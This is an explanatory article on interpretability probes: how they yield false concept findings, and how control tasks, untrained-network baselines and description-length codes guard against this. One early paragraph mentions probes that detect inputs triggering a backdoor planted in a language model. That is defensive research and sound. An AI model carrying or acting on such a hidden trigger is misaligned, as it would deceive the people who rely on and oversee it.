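# False concept discoveries by interpretability probes, and complexity penalties as a guard against them

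## What a probe is and how it can report a concept that is not there

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through many intermediate calculations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside the network represent. One of their most common tools is the probe, a small program trained to predict some property of the input from those numbers. A network sometimes does represent the property that a probe predicts well, but accurate prediction alone doesn't prove it. Probes also predict well from untrained networks, and a powerful enough probe can reproduce randomly assigned labels.

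Probing dates from about 2015. The earliest studies trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties, and others soon did the same with translation systems, sentence encoders and vision models (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Researchers have since used probes in safety work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes simple linear probes for a language model with a planted backdoor. The probes ranked an input that triggered the backdoor above an ordinary input more than 99% of the time.

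### Activations, probes and held-out data

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, which is a list of numbers called activations. Suppose a model whose vectors hold 4,096 numbers each is given the sentences "They fish for trout" and "The fish swam away". At the bottom of the stack, the model looks up a vector for the word "fish", so both sentences start with the same one. Higher layers mix in information from the surrounding words, and the two vectors become different. A researcher might ask whether the model, at some layer, represents the fact that "fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second. Part of speech is an example of a concept, which is a property that a person can write down as a label.

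To train a probe for nouns, a researcher takes 5,000 tokens, half of them nouns, from a text in which linguists have marked the parts of speech. She runs the text through the model and saves each token's vector at one layer. She trains the probe on 4,000 of these vectors and their labels, keeping the model's own weights fixed. The remaining 1,000 are held-out data, which she doesn't use in training, and she judges the probe by its accuracy on them.

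A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "noun" if the total is positive. This places a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, in the space of activations. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between the activations and the output, so its boundary can bend. Both are decoders, a term for any program that turns activations into a statement about a concept.

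Suppose the probe scores 88%. Belinkov asks whether such a score is high or low. The answer is not obvious because, as his notation shows, the score depends on the probe, the probe's labelled data, the network, and the network's training data. Drawing a conclusion about the network alone requires some way to separate out the probe's contribution.

### How a probe fits noise

Now replace the grammatical labels with coin tosses, so that "noun" and "other" mean nothing. The linear probe can still get all 4,000 training tokens right. The reason is a counting result that carries the name of Thomas Cover, although Cover himself credited several earlier authors with versions of it. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considered n points in d dimensions. There are 2^n ways to sort the points into two classes, and a flat boundary through the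 origin can produce some of them. Their number is

C(n, d) = 2 × the sum of (n − 1 choose i), for i from 0 to d − 1,

provided the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Suppose some boundary produces a given labelling of the first n points. If a boundary that produces this labelling also passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the point on either side, so the labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(n, d − 1) of the labellings give rise to two. Hence C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1), and applying this repeatedly yields the formula.

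When n is no larger than d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^(n − 1), so C(n, d) = 2^n and every labelling is possible. For example, a linear probe can fit any of the 2^4,000 labellings of 4,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions without error, provided their vectors are in general position. By the same formula, the share of labellings that a flat boundary can produce in 4,096 dimensions drops sharply with more examples, from about 98% for 8,000 points to exactly half for 8,192 and about 1% for 8,400. Cover therefore put the separating capacity of such a device at two random patterns per adjustable weight.

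From here on, capacity means the number of different labellings of the same examples that a family of probes can fit. Allowing curved boundaries raises capacity steeply. Cover showed that the count for flat boundaries also applies to curved ones, as long as the probe is linear in its weights. A probe that also uses squares and pairwise products of the 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million weights, and could fit any labelling of that many examples in suitably general position. The capacity of an MLP probe likewise grows with the width of its hidden layers.

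*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains that the number of labellings a flat boundary can produce does not depend on where the points lie, as long as they are in general position. Perfect training accuracy on 4,000 tokens is therefore just as achievable with an untrained model or a table of random numbers as with a trained model. Real activations are not always in general position. When they are not, flat boundaries produce fewer labellings. For example, every occurrence of "the" starts from the same vector at the bottom layer, so no probe there can label one occurrence a noun and another not. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the exact number of labellings is also harder to determine in such cases.

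Testing the probe on held-out data reveals this failure. The coin tosses for the 1,000 held-out tokens are unrelated to the training data, so with two balanced labels the probe scores about 50%, usually between 47% and 53%. Barez and colleagues warn that a highly nonlinear probe may construct a property out of random noise, and they too suspect that the test set is small when this happens.

Cover explained why fitting random labels does so little to determine the class of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if some of the boundaries that fit the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous for every labelling. He set aside the case in which points cluster by category. This clustering occurs when a probe for real nouns succeeds, with the vectors of unseen nouns lying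 near those of nouns in the training set. Held-out accuracy well above 50% therefore shows that the activations have some structure related to the labels, but it doesn't show what that structure is or whether the network's training put it there.

### Four kinds of false or overstated finding

A positive result can mislead in four ways: the result is due to chance, the decoder computed the concept itself, the decoder read some other concept, or the network does not use what the decoder read.

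Held-out data remove most chance fits, such as the perfect score on coin tosses, but these fits return when a researcher tries many layers, positions and probes and reports the best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience demonstration of this problem. A brain scan of a dead fish appeared to show responses to human emotions because the analysts had deliberately left out the correction for testing many locations at once. In the equivalent experiment on a network, researchers set all the weights of BERT, a widely studied language model, at random. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested, for each layer and each main direction of variation, whether the activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some combinations passed the usual 5% threshold, as about fifty would in a thousand such tests on pure noise. Researchers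 can address this with the standard corrections for multiple tests, or with a held-out set that nobody used to choose the probe.

A false discovery is harder to detect when the probe itself supplies the concept. Activations carry information about the input, if only because the network's processing depends on which word it is given. A probe can learn to recognise "trout" from its vector and store the fact that "trout" is a noun. Held-out accuracy will not reveal this, because most words in the held-out sentences also occurred in the training sentences. A probe with hidden layers can also infer the part of speech of "fish" from traces of the preceding word in the activations. In both cases, the probe supplies the grammatical knowledge. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that can be computed from the activations and one that the activations encode. Control tasks, which give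 each word a random but constant label, are one way to measure how much a probe can memorise.

In the third kind, the probe reads a concept that the activations do hold, but not the one the researcher is looking for. For part of speech, the standard example is word frequency. Words such as "the", "of" and "and" are very common and are not nouns, so a probe that responds only to frequency will sort many tokens correctly, including held-out tokens from the same sort of text. The error shows up only on examples that break the correlation, such as a test set of rare verbs and very common nouns. The researcher has to think of the rival concept before she can build such a set.

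The fourth kind is an overstatement. The activations may contain the part of speech in a readable form, but it does not follow that the network uses it, because nothing later in the network might depend on it. Belinkov reports an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy that produced this situation on purpose. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property from the activations.

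Testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. One method, amnesic probing, removes each vector's component along the direction the probe found, then measures whether the network's output gets worse. A clear decline is evidence that the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that finding no decline is weaker evidence against use, because the network may hold the same information in a second place.

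### Noise and untrained networks

The phrase "random activations" can mean two very different things. In the first case, the numbers have no relation to the input. For example, a generator might draw 4,096 new random numbers for every token, so "fish" gets one vector now and an unrelated one the next time it appears. No decoder of any size can predict parts of speech from these vectors on held-out data, except by luck.

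The second case is an untrained network, which has the same architecture as the real model but still has the random weights from which training would start. No learning has shaped its activations, but they still depend on the input. Because the weights stay fixed, the same words in the same order always give the same vector, and different words give a different one.

A theorem supports this for the most common kind of language model, the decoder-only transformer, in which each token's vector depends on that token and the ones before it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost surely never end in the same final vector. The proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for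 all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two texts. Weights drawn from an ordinary random distribution then have probability zero of falling in the zero-volume set. Training by gradient descent does not move them into it either, so the result holds before, during and after training. The team also compared about five billion pairs of texts on trained models and found no pair with the same vector.

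The text is also recoverable in practice. Given the vectors at every position and a copy of the network, the method of Nikolaou and colleagues works through the text one position at a time, trying candidate words until the network reproduces the vector at that position. On GPT-2 Small, an early and small language model, it recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the activations determine the input, and the difficulty lies in computing it.

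A decoder could first recover the sentence from the activations and then run an ordinary grammar program on it. At any layer, it would label parts of speech about as well as the grammar program does, but the decoder would be identifying them itself. By the theorem, it could recover the sentence from an untrained network as well as from a trained one. Asking only whether such a network's activations contain the part of speech is rather uninformative, because they contain the whole text so far and anything that can be worked out from it.

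Much smaller decoders benefit as well. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a linear probe can already read much of the information about part of speech from the vectors that a model looks up for each word, and this information survives random layers. A random layer can even help. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proved that a single, wide enough layer with random weights will, with high probability, transform two sets of points so that a flat boundary can separate them.

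Testing on held-out data is therefore enough to prevent false discoveries when the activity is pure noise, however large the decoder is. It is not enough when the network is untrained, because the decoder's predictions on new examples are correct, and the error lies in crediting the network with what the decoder computed.

### Charging the decoder for its size

The proposed remedy is to count every bit needed to write out the decoder, including its weights, against the finding. A decoder that stores the part of speech of ten thousand words is long, and one that reconstructs the sentence and then applies the rules of English grammar must include those rules. A decoder that only checks which side of a boundary a vector falls on can be much shorter, particularly if a rough boundary is enough. A shorter decoder has less room for stored answers or grammar rules, so more of the sorting into nouns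 and other words must already be present in the activations.

A penalty on the decoder's length must be combined with a penalty for errors, because the shortest decoder outputs "noun" every time. The usual way to put both on one scale is to count the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the decoder. Barez and colleagues describe this as a change from asking "can we extract it?" to asking "how easily can we extract it?"

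## Comparing a probe with random labels and untrained networks

Researchers can expose many false findings without a complexity penalty by repeating the probing experiment with one thing changed. In a control task, they replace the real labels with random ones to see how much of the probe's score could have come from memorisation. Probing an untrained network shows how much of the score doesn't depend on training. A third comparison, using a network trained on data in which the concept was no help, tests whether a probe's ability to read a concept is evidence that the network needs it. A probe can pass all three tests while reading a different concept, such as word frequency.

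### Control tasks

If each token gets its own random label, nothing a probe learns from the training tokens helps with the held-out ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead draws one random label for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, and gives it to every occurrence of that word. If "fish" is randomly labelled an adjective, it is an adjective in both "They fish for trout" and "The fish swam away", so a probe that memorised this label during training will also get "fish" right in new sentences. Because one word's label gives no information about another's, the probe has to recognise each word from its activations and recall that word's label, rather than learn a general rule.

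To run this comparison on the noun probe, a researcher draws one random label for each word type and assigns it to every token of that word, in both the training and held-out data. She then trains a new probe on the same saved activations, with the same architecture, number of examples and stopping rule. The random labels should be drawn in the same proportions as the real ones, so that guessing is about equally easy in both tasks. The highest accuracy she can expect on the random labels is the share of held-out tokens whose word also occurs in the training text, plus any correct guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task the probe's selectivity.

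They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that runs two layers of a recurrent network over a sentence in both directions. The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated English text, with 39,832 sentences for training. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
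|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the control task. Its low selectivity means that it could have reached most of its real-task score by memorising the parts of speech, though it doesn't prove that it did. The score is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, getting 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right.

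Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score by 12 points but barely lowered the score on the real task. Dropout, which switches off a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of an MLP with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Dropout is meant to narrow the gap between training and held-out accuracy, but that gap is already small for a probe that has memorised word labels, because the same words appear in the held-out text. Penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences could raise selectivity, but only at some settings.

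On a harder task, the choice of probe was less clear. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically, as "trout" depends on "for". In the control version, each word type followed an arbitrary rule and always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which extends a linear probe to pairs of vectors, scored 89.0% and 82.4%. A penalty on large weights raised the MLP's selectivity to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on the real task to 90.5%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. A researcher who always picks the most selective probe can therefore miss a concept that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

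### Objections to random word labels

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs a baseline but thought this one was poorly designed. The control gives each word one fixed label, so it lacks the ambiguity of real language, where "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The best possible solution to the control is therefore to look up the label the word had in the training text, or to return the most common label if the word is new. They point out that this "probe" has no learned parameters, although a count of bits would still include the stored table.

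The control task tests whether a probe supplies the concept itself by memorising words. Context never helps in this task, so the control score cannot measure how well a probe infers that "fish" is a verb from traces of the word "they". A probe that does its own grammatical inference, without storing many words, can therefore have high selectivity.

Pimentel and colleagues also question why researchers should penalise memorisation, given that people who learn a language memorise its words. They would always choose the most accurate probe, whatever its size, because they think probing should estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. Any probe's errors give a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding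 it.

Hewitt and Liang found that the MLP often tagged the "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often tagged it correctly. They suspected that the MLP had combined two separate cues, the plural ending and being part of a name, into a distinction that ELMo does not make. Pimentel and colleagues answered that the MLP was more accurate overall, so preferring the linear probe would mean accepting more errors in total. Neither explanation has been tested directly. However, the mutual-information argument works poorly as a way to study networks. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if different sentences always produce different activations, a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about English and nothing about the network. They accept this and recommend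 that researchers find a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract a concept.

Pimentel and colleagues use a baseline, called a control function, that keeps the real labels but removes the context from the activations. It replaces each activation vector with a fixed vector for the word it came from, such as one from fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors. The gain is how much more the original activations reduce uncertainty about the label than the fixed vectors do. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits per token to begin with, 0.39 bits given fastText and 0.23 bits given a multilingual version of BERT. The estimated gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. It was positive in only five of eleven languages. True gains cannot be negative, because the activations determine the word, and they attribute the negative estimates to probes trained on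 limited data. Part of speech is the standard example in the field, but it is a poor test of whether a network uses context, because most words are barely ambiguous in their part of speech.

A different problem emerged when Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used a language model as its own probe. They kept GPT-2 fixed and trained a prefix, a series of 200 artificial token vectors placed before the sentence, so that GPT-2 itself would output the part of speech. They compared this with an MLP probe and a logistic regression probe, and repeated everything on a GPT-2 with all its parameters reset at random. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

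| Decoder | Trained, real task | Trained, control task | Random, real task | Random, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

On the trained model, the prefix was the least selective of the three decoders. But on the random model it was hardly more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which suggested that it learned very little on its own. Li and colleagues concluded that the control task was misleading. All three decoders did far worse on the random labels when the model was random too, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The control task attributes any success on random labels to the probe alone, on the assumption that the activations cannot contain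 those labels.

Li and colleagues give good evidence that the prefix fails on a random network, but this does not rule out that it stores answers itself on the trained one. A prefix works by steering the network's layers, and it has little to steer when their weights are random. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. On the trained model, the prefix reproduces 74% of arbitrary labels, so it can store a great many answers. The random network is a fairer comparison for a probe that sits outside the network and only reads from it.

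### Untrained networks

To use an untrained network as a baseline, a researcher keeps the text, the real labels and the probe, but takes the activations from a network with random weights. If the probe computes the concept itself, either by memorising words or by inferring the answer from context, it should do nearly as well as it did on the trained network, provided the input is about as easy to read from the random network's activations.

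In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed recurrent networks trained on translation, language modelling and other tasks, alongside an untrained one. When they used all the labelled data, the best trained networks, which were language models, beat the untrained network by only a few percentage points. They suspected that with so many examples the probes could memorise configurations of words and their tags. When they gave the probes less training data, the trained networks clearly outperformed the untrained one, as Hewitt and Liang recount. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify nearby words, and these worked best on the untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study of sentence vectors by Conneau and colleagues, also from 2018, as an early case of high probe accuracy on randomised embeddings.

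Hewitt and Liang combined their control task with a baseline, an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on this network, against 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. An MLP probe did slightly better on the untrained network than on ELMo's second layer, with 97.1% against 97.0%. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer seems to add almost nothing over the untrained network.

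The linear probe's selectivity did distinguish the untrained network from ELMo, at 20.6 on the untrained network, 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on the second. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe there must rely more on some grammatical information produced by training. The objection from Li and colleagues does not apply to this use of the control task, because it compares one probe across several sets of activations rather than assessing the probe alone. The argument is still indirect. On grammatical dependencies, accuracy alone showed a difference, with the bilinear probe scoring 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

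Each of these studies leaves open how large a gap should count as meaningful. Random networks differ from one another, so a probe on a trained network could outscore a probe on one of them by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical test for whether a gap is larger than chance would explain.

The demonstration with film reviews and a randomised BERT produced two kinds of false finding. The first was scattered correlations between activations and sentiment, which a correction for multiple tests would remove, as it would the responses in the dead fish's brain scan. The second was that a simple probe predicted sentiment from the random network at better than chance accuracy on held-out reviews. The words of a review still shape the random network's activations, and if the probe's accuracy reflects a real relationship between those words and sentiment, no correction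 will remove it. Chance is the wrong baseline here, so the test uses random networks instead.

The steps are simple. Choose a statistic, such as the probe's held-out accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. Then draw B networks with the same architecture and random weights, train a new probe on each in exactly the same way and compute the same statistic. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

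p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were only one more random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in a ranking with B random networks, so it would come first with probability 1 / (B + 1). With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one random network matches the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to meet the usual 5% threshold.

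The researchers ran the test on three concepts, each time with 20 random networks and tenfold cross-validation, which holds out each tenth of the data in turn. They first used linear probes to read sentiment from BERT on 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. Its lead over the random networks widened towards the later layers but was not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, using 500 sentences, all the effects shrank substantially and only the middle layers still passed the test.

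For the third concept, location, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on the places' names. This time the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer. Probes on those embeddings beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations (a Z-score of about 100). Probes on the last layers of the trained model beat those on the randomised layers with a Z-score of about 25. So the later layers had learned something about geography, but much of what a probe could find was already in the word embeddings.

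BERT may still represent sentiment despite the sentiment result. Twenty networks and a thousand sentences make a coarse test, and the trend in the later layers suggests that it does. A pass shows only that the trained weights make the concept easier for this probe to read than random weights do. The same procedure works for other statistics and decoders. It is relevant to sparse autoencoders, which search for concepts without labels and can produce plausible findings on random networks.

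### Networks that had no use for the concept

A concept can pass these tests even if the network does not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, drawn from the full data. They then trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units to tell past from present tense in new sentences. No tense-carrying word appeared in both the probe's training and test sets, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

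For a recurrent model that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe scored 82.93% when the model was trained on mixed tenses and 82.79% when it was trained on the past tense alone. Guessing would give 50%. The team repeated this with four model designs and two more concepts, whether the subject is singular and whether the object is. Removing the need for the concept never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. The models trained on one tense also did about as well as the others on past-tense test pairs, so they lacked nothing the task required. The filtering was imperfect, since the automatic tense labels matched the probing benchmark's labels on only 89% of sentences. Some present-tense sentences probably remained, but they seem too few to explain a difference of almost zero.

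Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started from. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on all the pairs, the tense probe's accuracy for the same recurrent model fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Accuracy still hardly depended on whether the task needed tense (63.75% with mixed tenses and 63.07% with the past tense alone). Some of the remaining accuracy above 50% may come from information that any network passes on from its input.

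An artificial task showed this more cleanly. A model had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at a random place in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it in the model's activations far more often than chance. Models with fewer hidden units solved the task equally well and retained less information about the c. Shrinking the probe did not consistently make the c harder to detect, and probes with 10 to 1,000 units in each hidden layer all detected it. A small decoder can correctly read a concept that the network does not use, so penalizing decoder size will not expose a false claim that the network uses it.

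This comparison takes more work than the others because the tester has to train the network again. Ravichander and colleagues expect it to work for most text classification tasks with a small set of answers. It is much less practical for a large language model, because retraining is expensive and almost any property of a text helps a little in predicting the next word. The practical alternative is an intervention such as amnesic probing.

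### Choosing and reporting the comparisons

An untrained network used as a baseline can have all its weights reset or only some of them. Resetting all of them measures the effect of training as a whole, while keeping the trained word embeddings and resetting the layers above them measures what those layers contribute. The partial reset is the better baseline for a claim about context, such as that a model has worked out that "fish" is a verb in a particular sentence, because the main alternative explanation is that the word vectors supply most of the answer. An MLP probe for parts of speech scored 97.1% on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, which kept ELMo's word vectors, but 47.89% on the GPT-2 that Li and colleagues reset completely. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the architecture and how long the probe was trained, but reporting only a full reset could make almost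 any trained model look impressive. It is better to run both baselines if there is enough compute.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists baselines that need less compute, including resetting a single block of layers, shuffling the labels and randomly rotating the activations. Shuffling the labels tests only whether a probe's score could be due to chance. Rotating the activations doesn't test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can get the same score by rotating its weights to match. Rotation is a suitable test for methods that interpret individual coordinates of the activations.

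Twenty random networks are enough for one test at the 5% level, but not for a search through the layers. If a researcher tests 12 layers separately and divides the 5% threshold by 12, the smallest possible p-value has to be below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. She can instead compare the accuracy of the best layer in the trained network with that of the best layer in each random network. Twenty random networks are then enough, but the conclusion applies to the whole network rather than to a particular layer. The random networks need no training, but each requires one pass over the text and a new probe for each layer.

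A researcher reporting probe results should give the accuracies on the real task and the control task separately, since very different pairs of scores can produce the same selectivity. She should also report the spread of scores among the random networks along with the p-value, which weights were random, how large the probe was, and its accuracy at several training set sizes. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, probes on trained and untrained networks had nearly the same accuracy with all the labelled data but clearly different accuracy with less of it. An online code, which is one way to measure a decoder's complexity in bits, adds up a probe's errors over a series of growing training sets like this.

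## Measuring how many bits a concept costs to read out

Control tasks and untrained networks provide baselines for a probe's accuracy, but they leave the probe's size out of the score. Description length includes it by counting the total bits needed to encode the labels and the probe. This measure comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the principle is that the shortest description of a set of data provides the best explanation of it.

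Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied this principle to probes. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The two may agree beforehand on anything that doesn't depend on the labels, such as the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed. The sender must then transmit every label without error. The researcher only calculates how long the message would be.

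If the sender ignores the activations, she can use a uniform code, which takes log2 K bits for each of n labels with K possible values. The 4,000 training labels of the noun probe would take 4,000 bits, and a choice among 45 part-of-speech tags would take about 5.5 bits per token. The sender can save bits if the activations help the receiver predict the labels. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so she also needs bits to convey it to him.

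### From predicted probabilities to bits

A probe outputs a probability for each label. To turn these into a code, the sender gives short codewords to probable labels and long ones to improbable labels. The receiver has to know where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. This limits how many short codewords there can be. A codeword of L bits rules out every longer string that starts with it, which is a share 2^(−L) of all strings, and these shares cannot add up to more than 1. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives this rule, the Kraft inequality, for a code with lengths L(u):

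sum over u of 2^(−L(u)) ≤ 1.

A codeword of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so a label assigned probability q should get a codeword of −log2 q bits. If the labels actually occur with probabilities p, the average codeword length is the sum of p × (−log2 q) over the labels. This is the cross-entropy, and it is smallest when q equals p.

These ideal lengths are seldom whole numbers. A method called arithmetic coding gets round this by encoding a whole sequence together, with little overhead, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) explains. For a probe p, activations x and labels y, the cost of the labels is then

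L(y | x) = − sum over i of log2 p(y_i | x_i).

This is the loss that most probes minimise in training, summed over all examples. Most software uses natural logarithms, so the researcher has to divide the sum by 0.693 to get bits.

The number of bits depends on the probe's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose the noun probe is right on 88% of tokens. If it always gives its answer a probability of 88%, each label takes 0.53 bits on average. If it always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, each mistake takes about 10 bits and the average rises to 1.20 bits, more than the labels would take without a probe.

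### Two-part and variational codes

The simplest way to pay for the probe is to send its weights θ first and then the labels:

L(two-part) = L(θ) + L(y | x, θ).

Weights are continuous, so the sender has to round them. Sending m rounded weights θ takes −log2(α(θ) × ε^m) bits, where ε is the rounding step and α is an agreed prior, a probability distribution over weights. To compute the total code length, the researcher fixes α and ε, trains the probe, rounds its weights and adds these bits to the cross-entropy of the rounded probe.

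This is usually a poor code for a neural network. At 8 bits per number, a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant takes 32,776 bits to send. Even if it predicted all 4,000 noun labels perfectly, the message would be about eight times as long as the uniform code. With a million labels, the same probe would add only 0.03 bits per label.

The variational code saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as the labels require. It replaces the single set of weights with a distribution β over weights, and its length is

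L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) + expected value, for θ drawn from β, of L(y | x, θ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL term, measures how far β is from the prior, and gives the number of bits needed to encode the decoder. The expected loss gives the number of bits needed to encode the data. Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β for that weight matches the prior, the weight takes no bits to encode. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits.

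To compute the code, the researcher fixes the prior and gives each weight a learnable mean and spread. At each training step, the program draws weights from β, measures the cross-entropy on a batch and scales it to the full data set. It then adds the KL term and adjusts the means and spreads to reduce the total. After training, the researcher reports the two terms and their sum.

Voita and Titov use the bits-back argument to justify counting only the KL term, even though sending one exact set of weights takes more bits. The sender chooses the weights from β by using the bits of another message in place of random numbers. Once the receiver has all the labels, he can repeat the training, work out β and recover the other message from the weights. Those bits carried useful information, so they don't count towards the number needed to send the labels. The KL term depends on the prior, so a different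 prior would give a different code length.

### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. The receiver trains the same probe himself, on the labels he has already received. The researcher computes its length as follows:

1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into blocks that end at positions t_1 < t_2 < … < t_S = n.
2. Charge log2 K bits for each label in the first block.
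3. Train a probe on all the blocks so far, and charge its cross-entropy on the next block, before training on that block.
4. Repeat step 3 until every label has been paid for, and add up the charges.

As a formula,

L(online) = t_1 × log2 K − sum over i from 1 to S − 1 of log2 p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | activations),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. The receiver can follow along because he has the same activations, seed and training procedure.

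Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels that take two values:

| Labels | Probe trained on | Cost in bits | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 60 | 0.3 |
| 401–1,000 | first 400 | 120 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 330 | 0.33 |

The uniform code would take 1,000 bits, so the online code's 330 bits compress the labels about threefold. To see how much of the 330 bits is due to the decoder, the researcher trains a final probe on all 1,000 labels and measures its total cross-entropy on them. Suppose this is 180 bits. Someone who already had the final probe could then send the labels in 150 fewer bits than the online code uses. Voita and Titov interpret this difference as the model's share of the code length. If the final probe's 180 bits are spread evenly over the labels, 82 of the 150 bits come from the first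 block and only 12 from the last, so the decoder's share depends mainly on how many examples the probe needs to learn.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this kind of difference the regret of the code. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly uses the online code to estimate the length of the final predictor alone.

If the 1,000 labels are instead independent coin tosses, the first 100 again take 100 bits. A probe that gave both labels a probability of 50% would need 1 bit for each of the others. But a probe that has fitted noise tends to be overconfident. If it gives about 75% to the label it predicts and is right half the time, it needs about 1.2 bits per label. The remaining 900 labels then take about 1,080 bits, for a total of about 1,180, compared with 1,000 without a probe. The online code exposes chance fits because it encodes each label before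 the probe trains on it, so a large probe can't shorten the code by memorising the labels it has seen.

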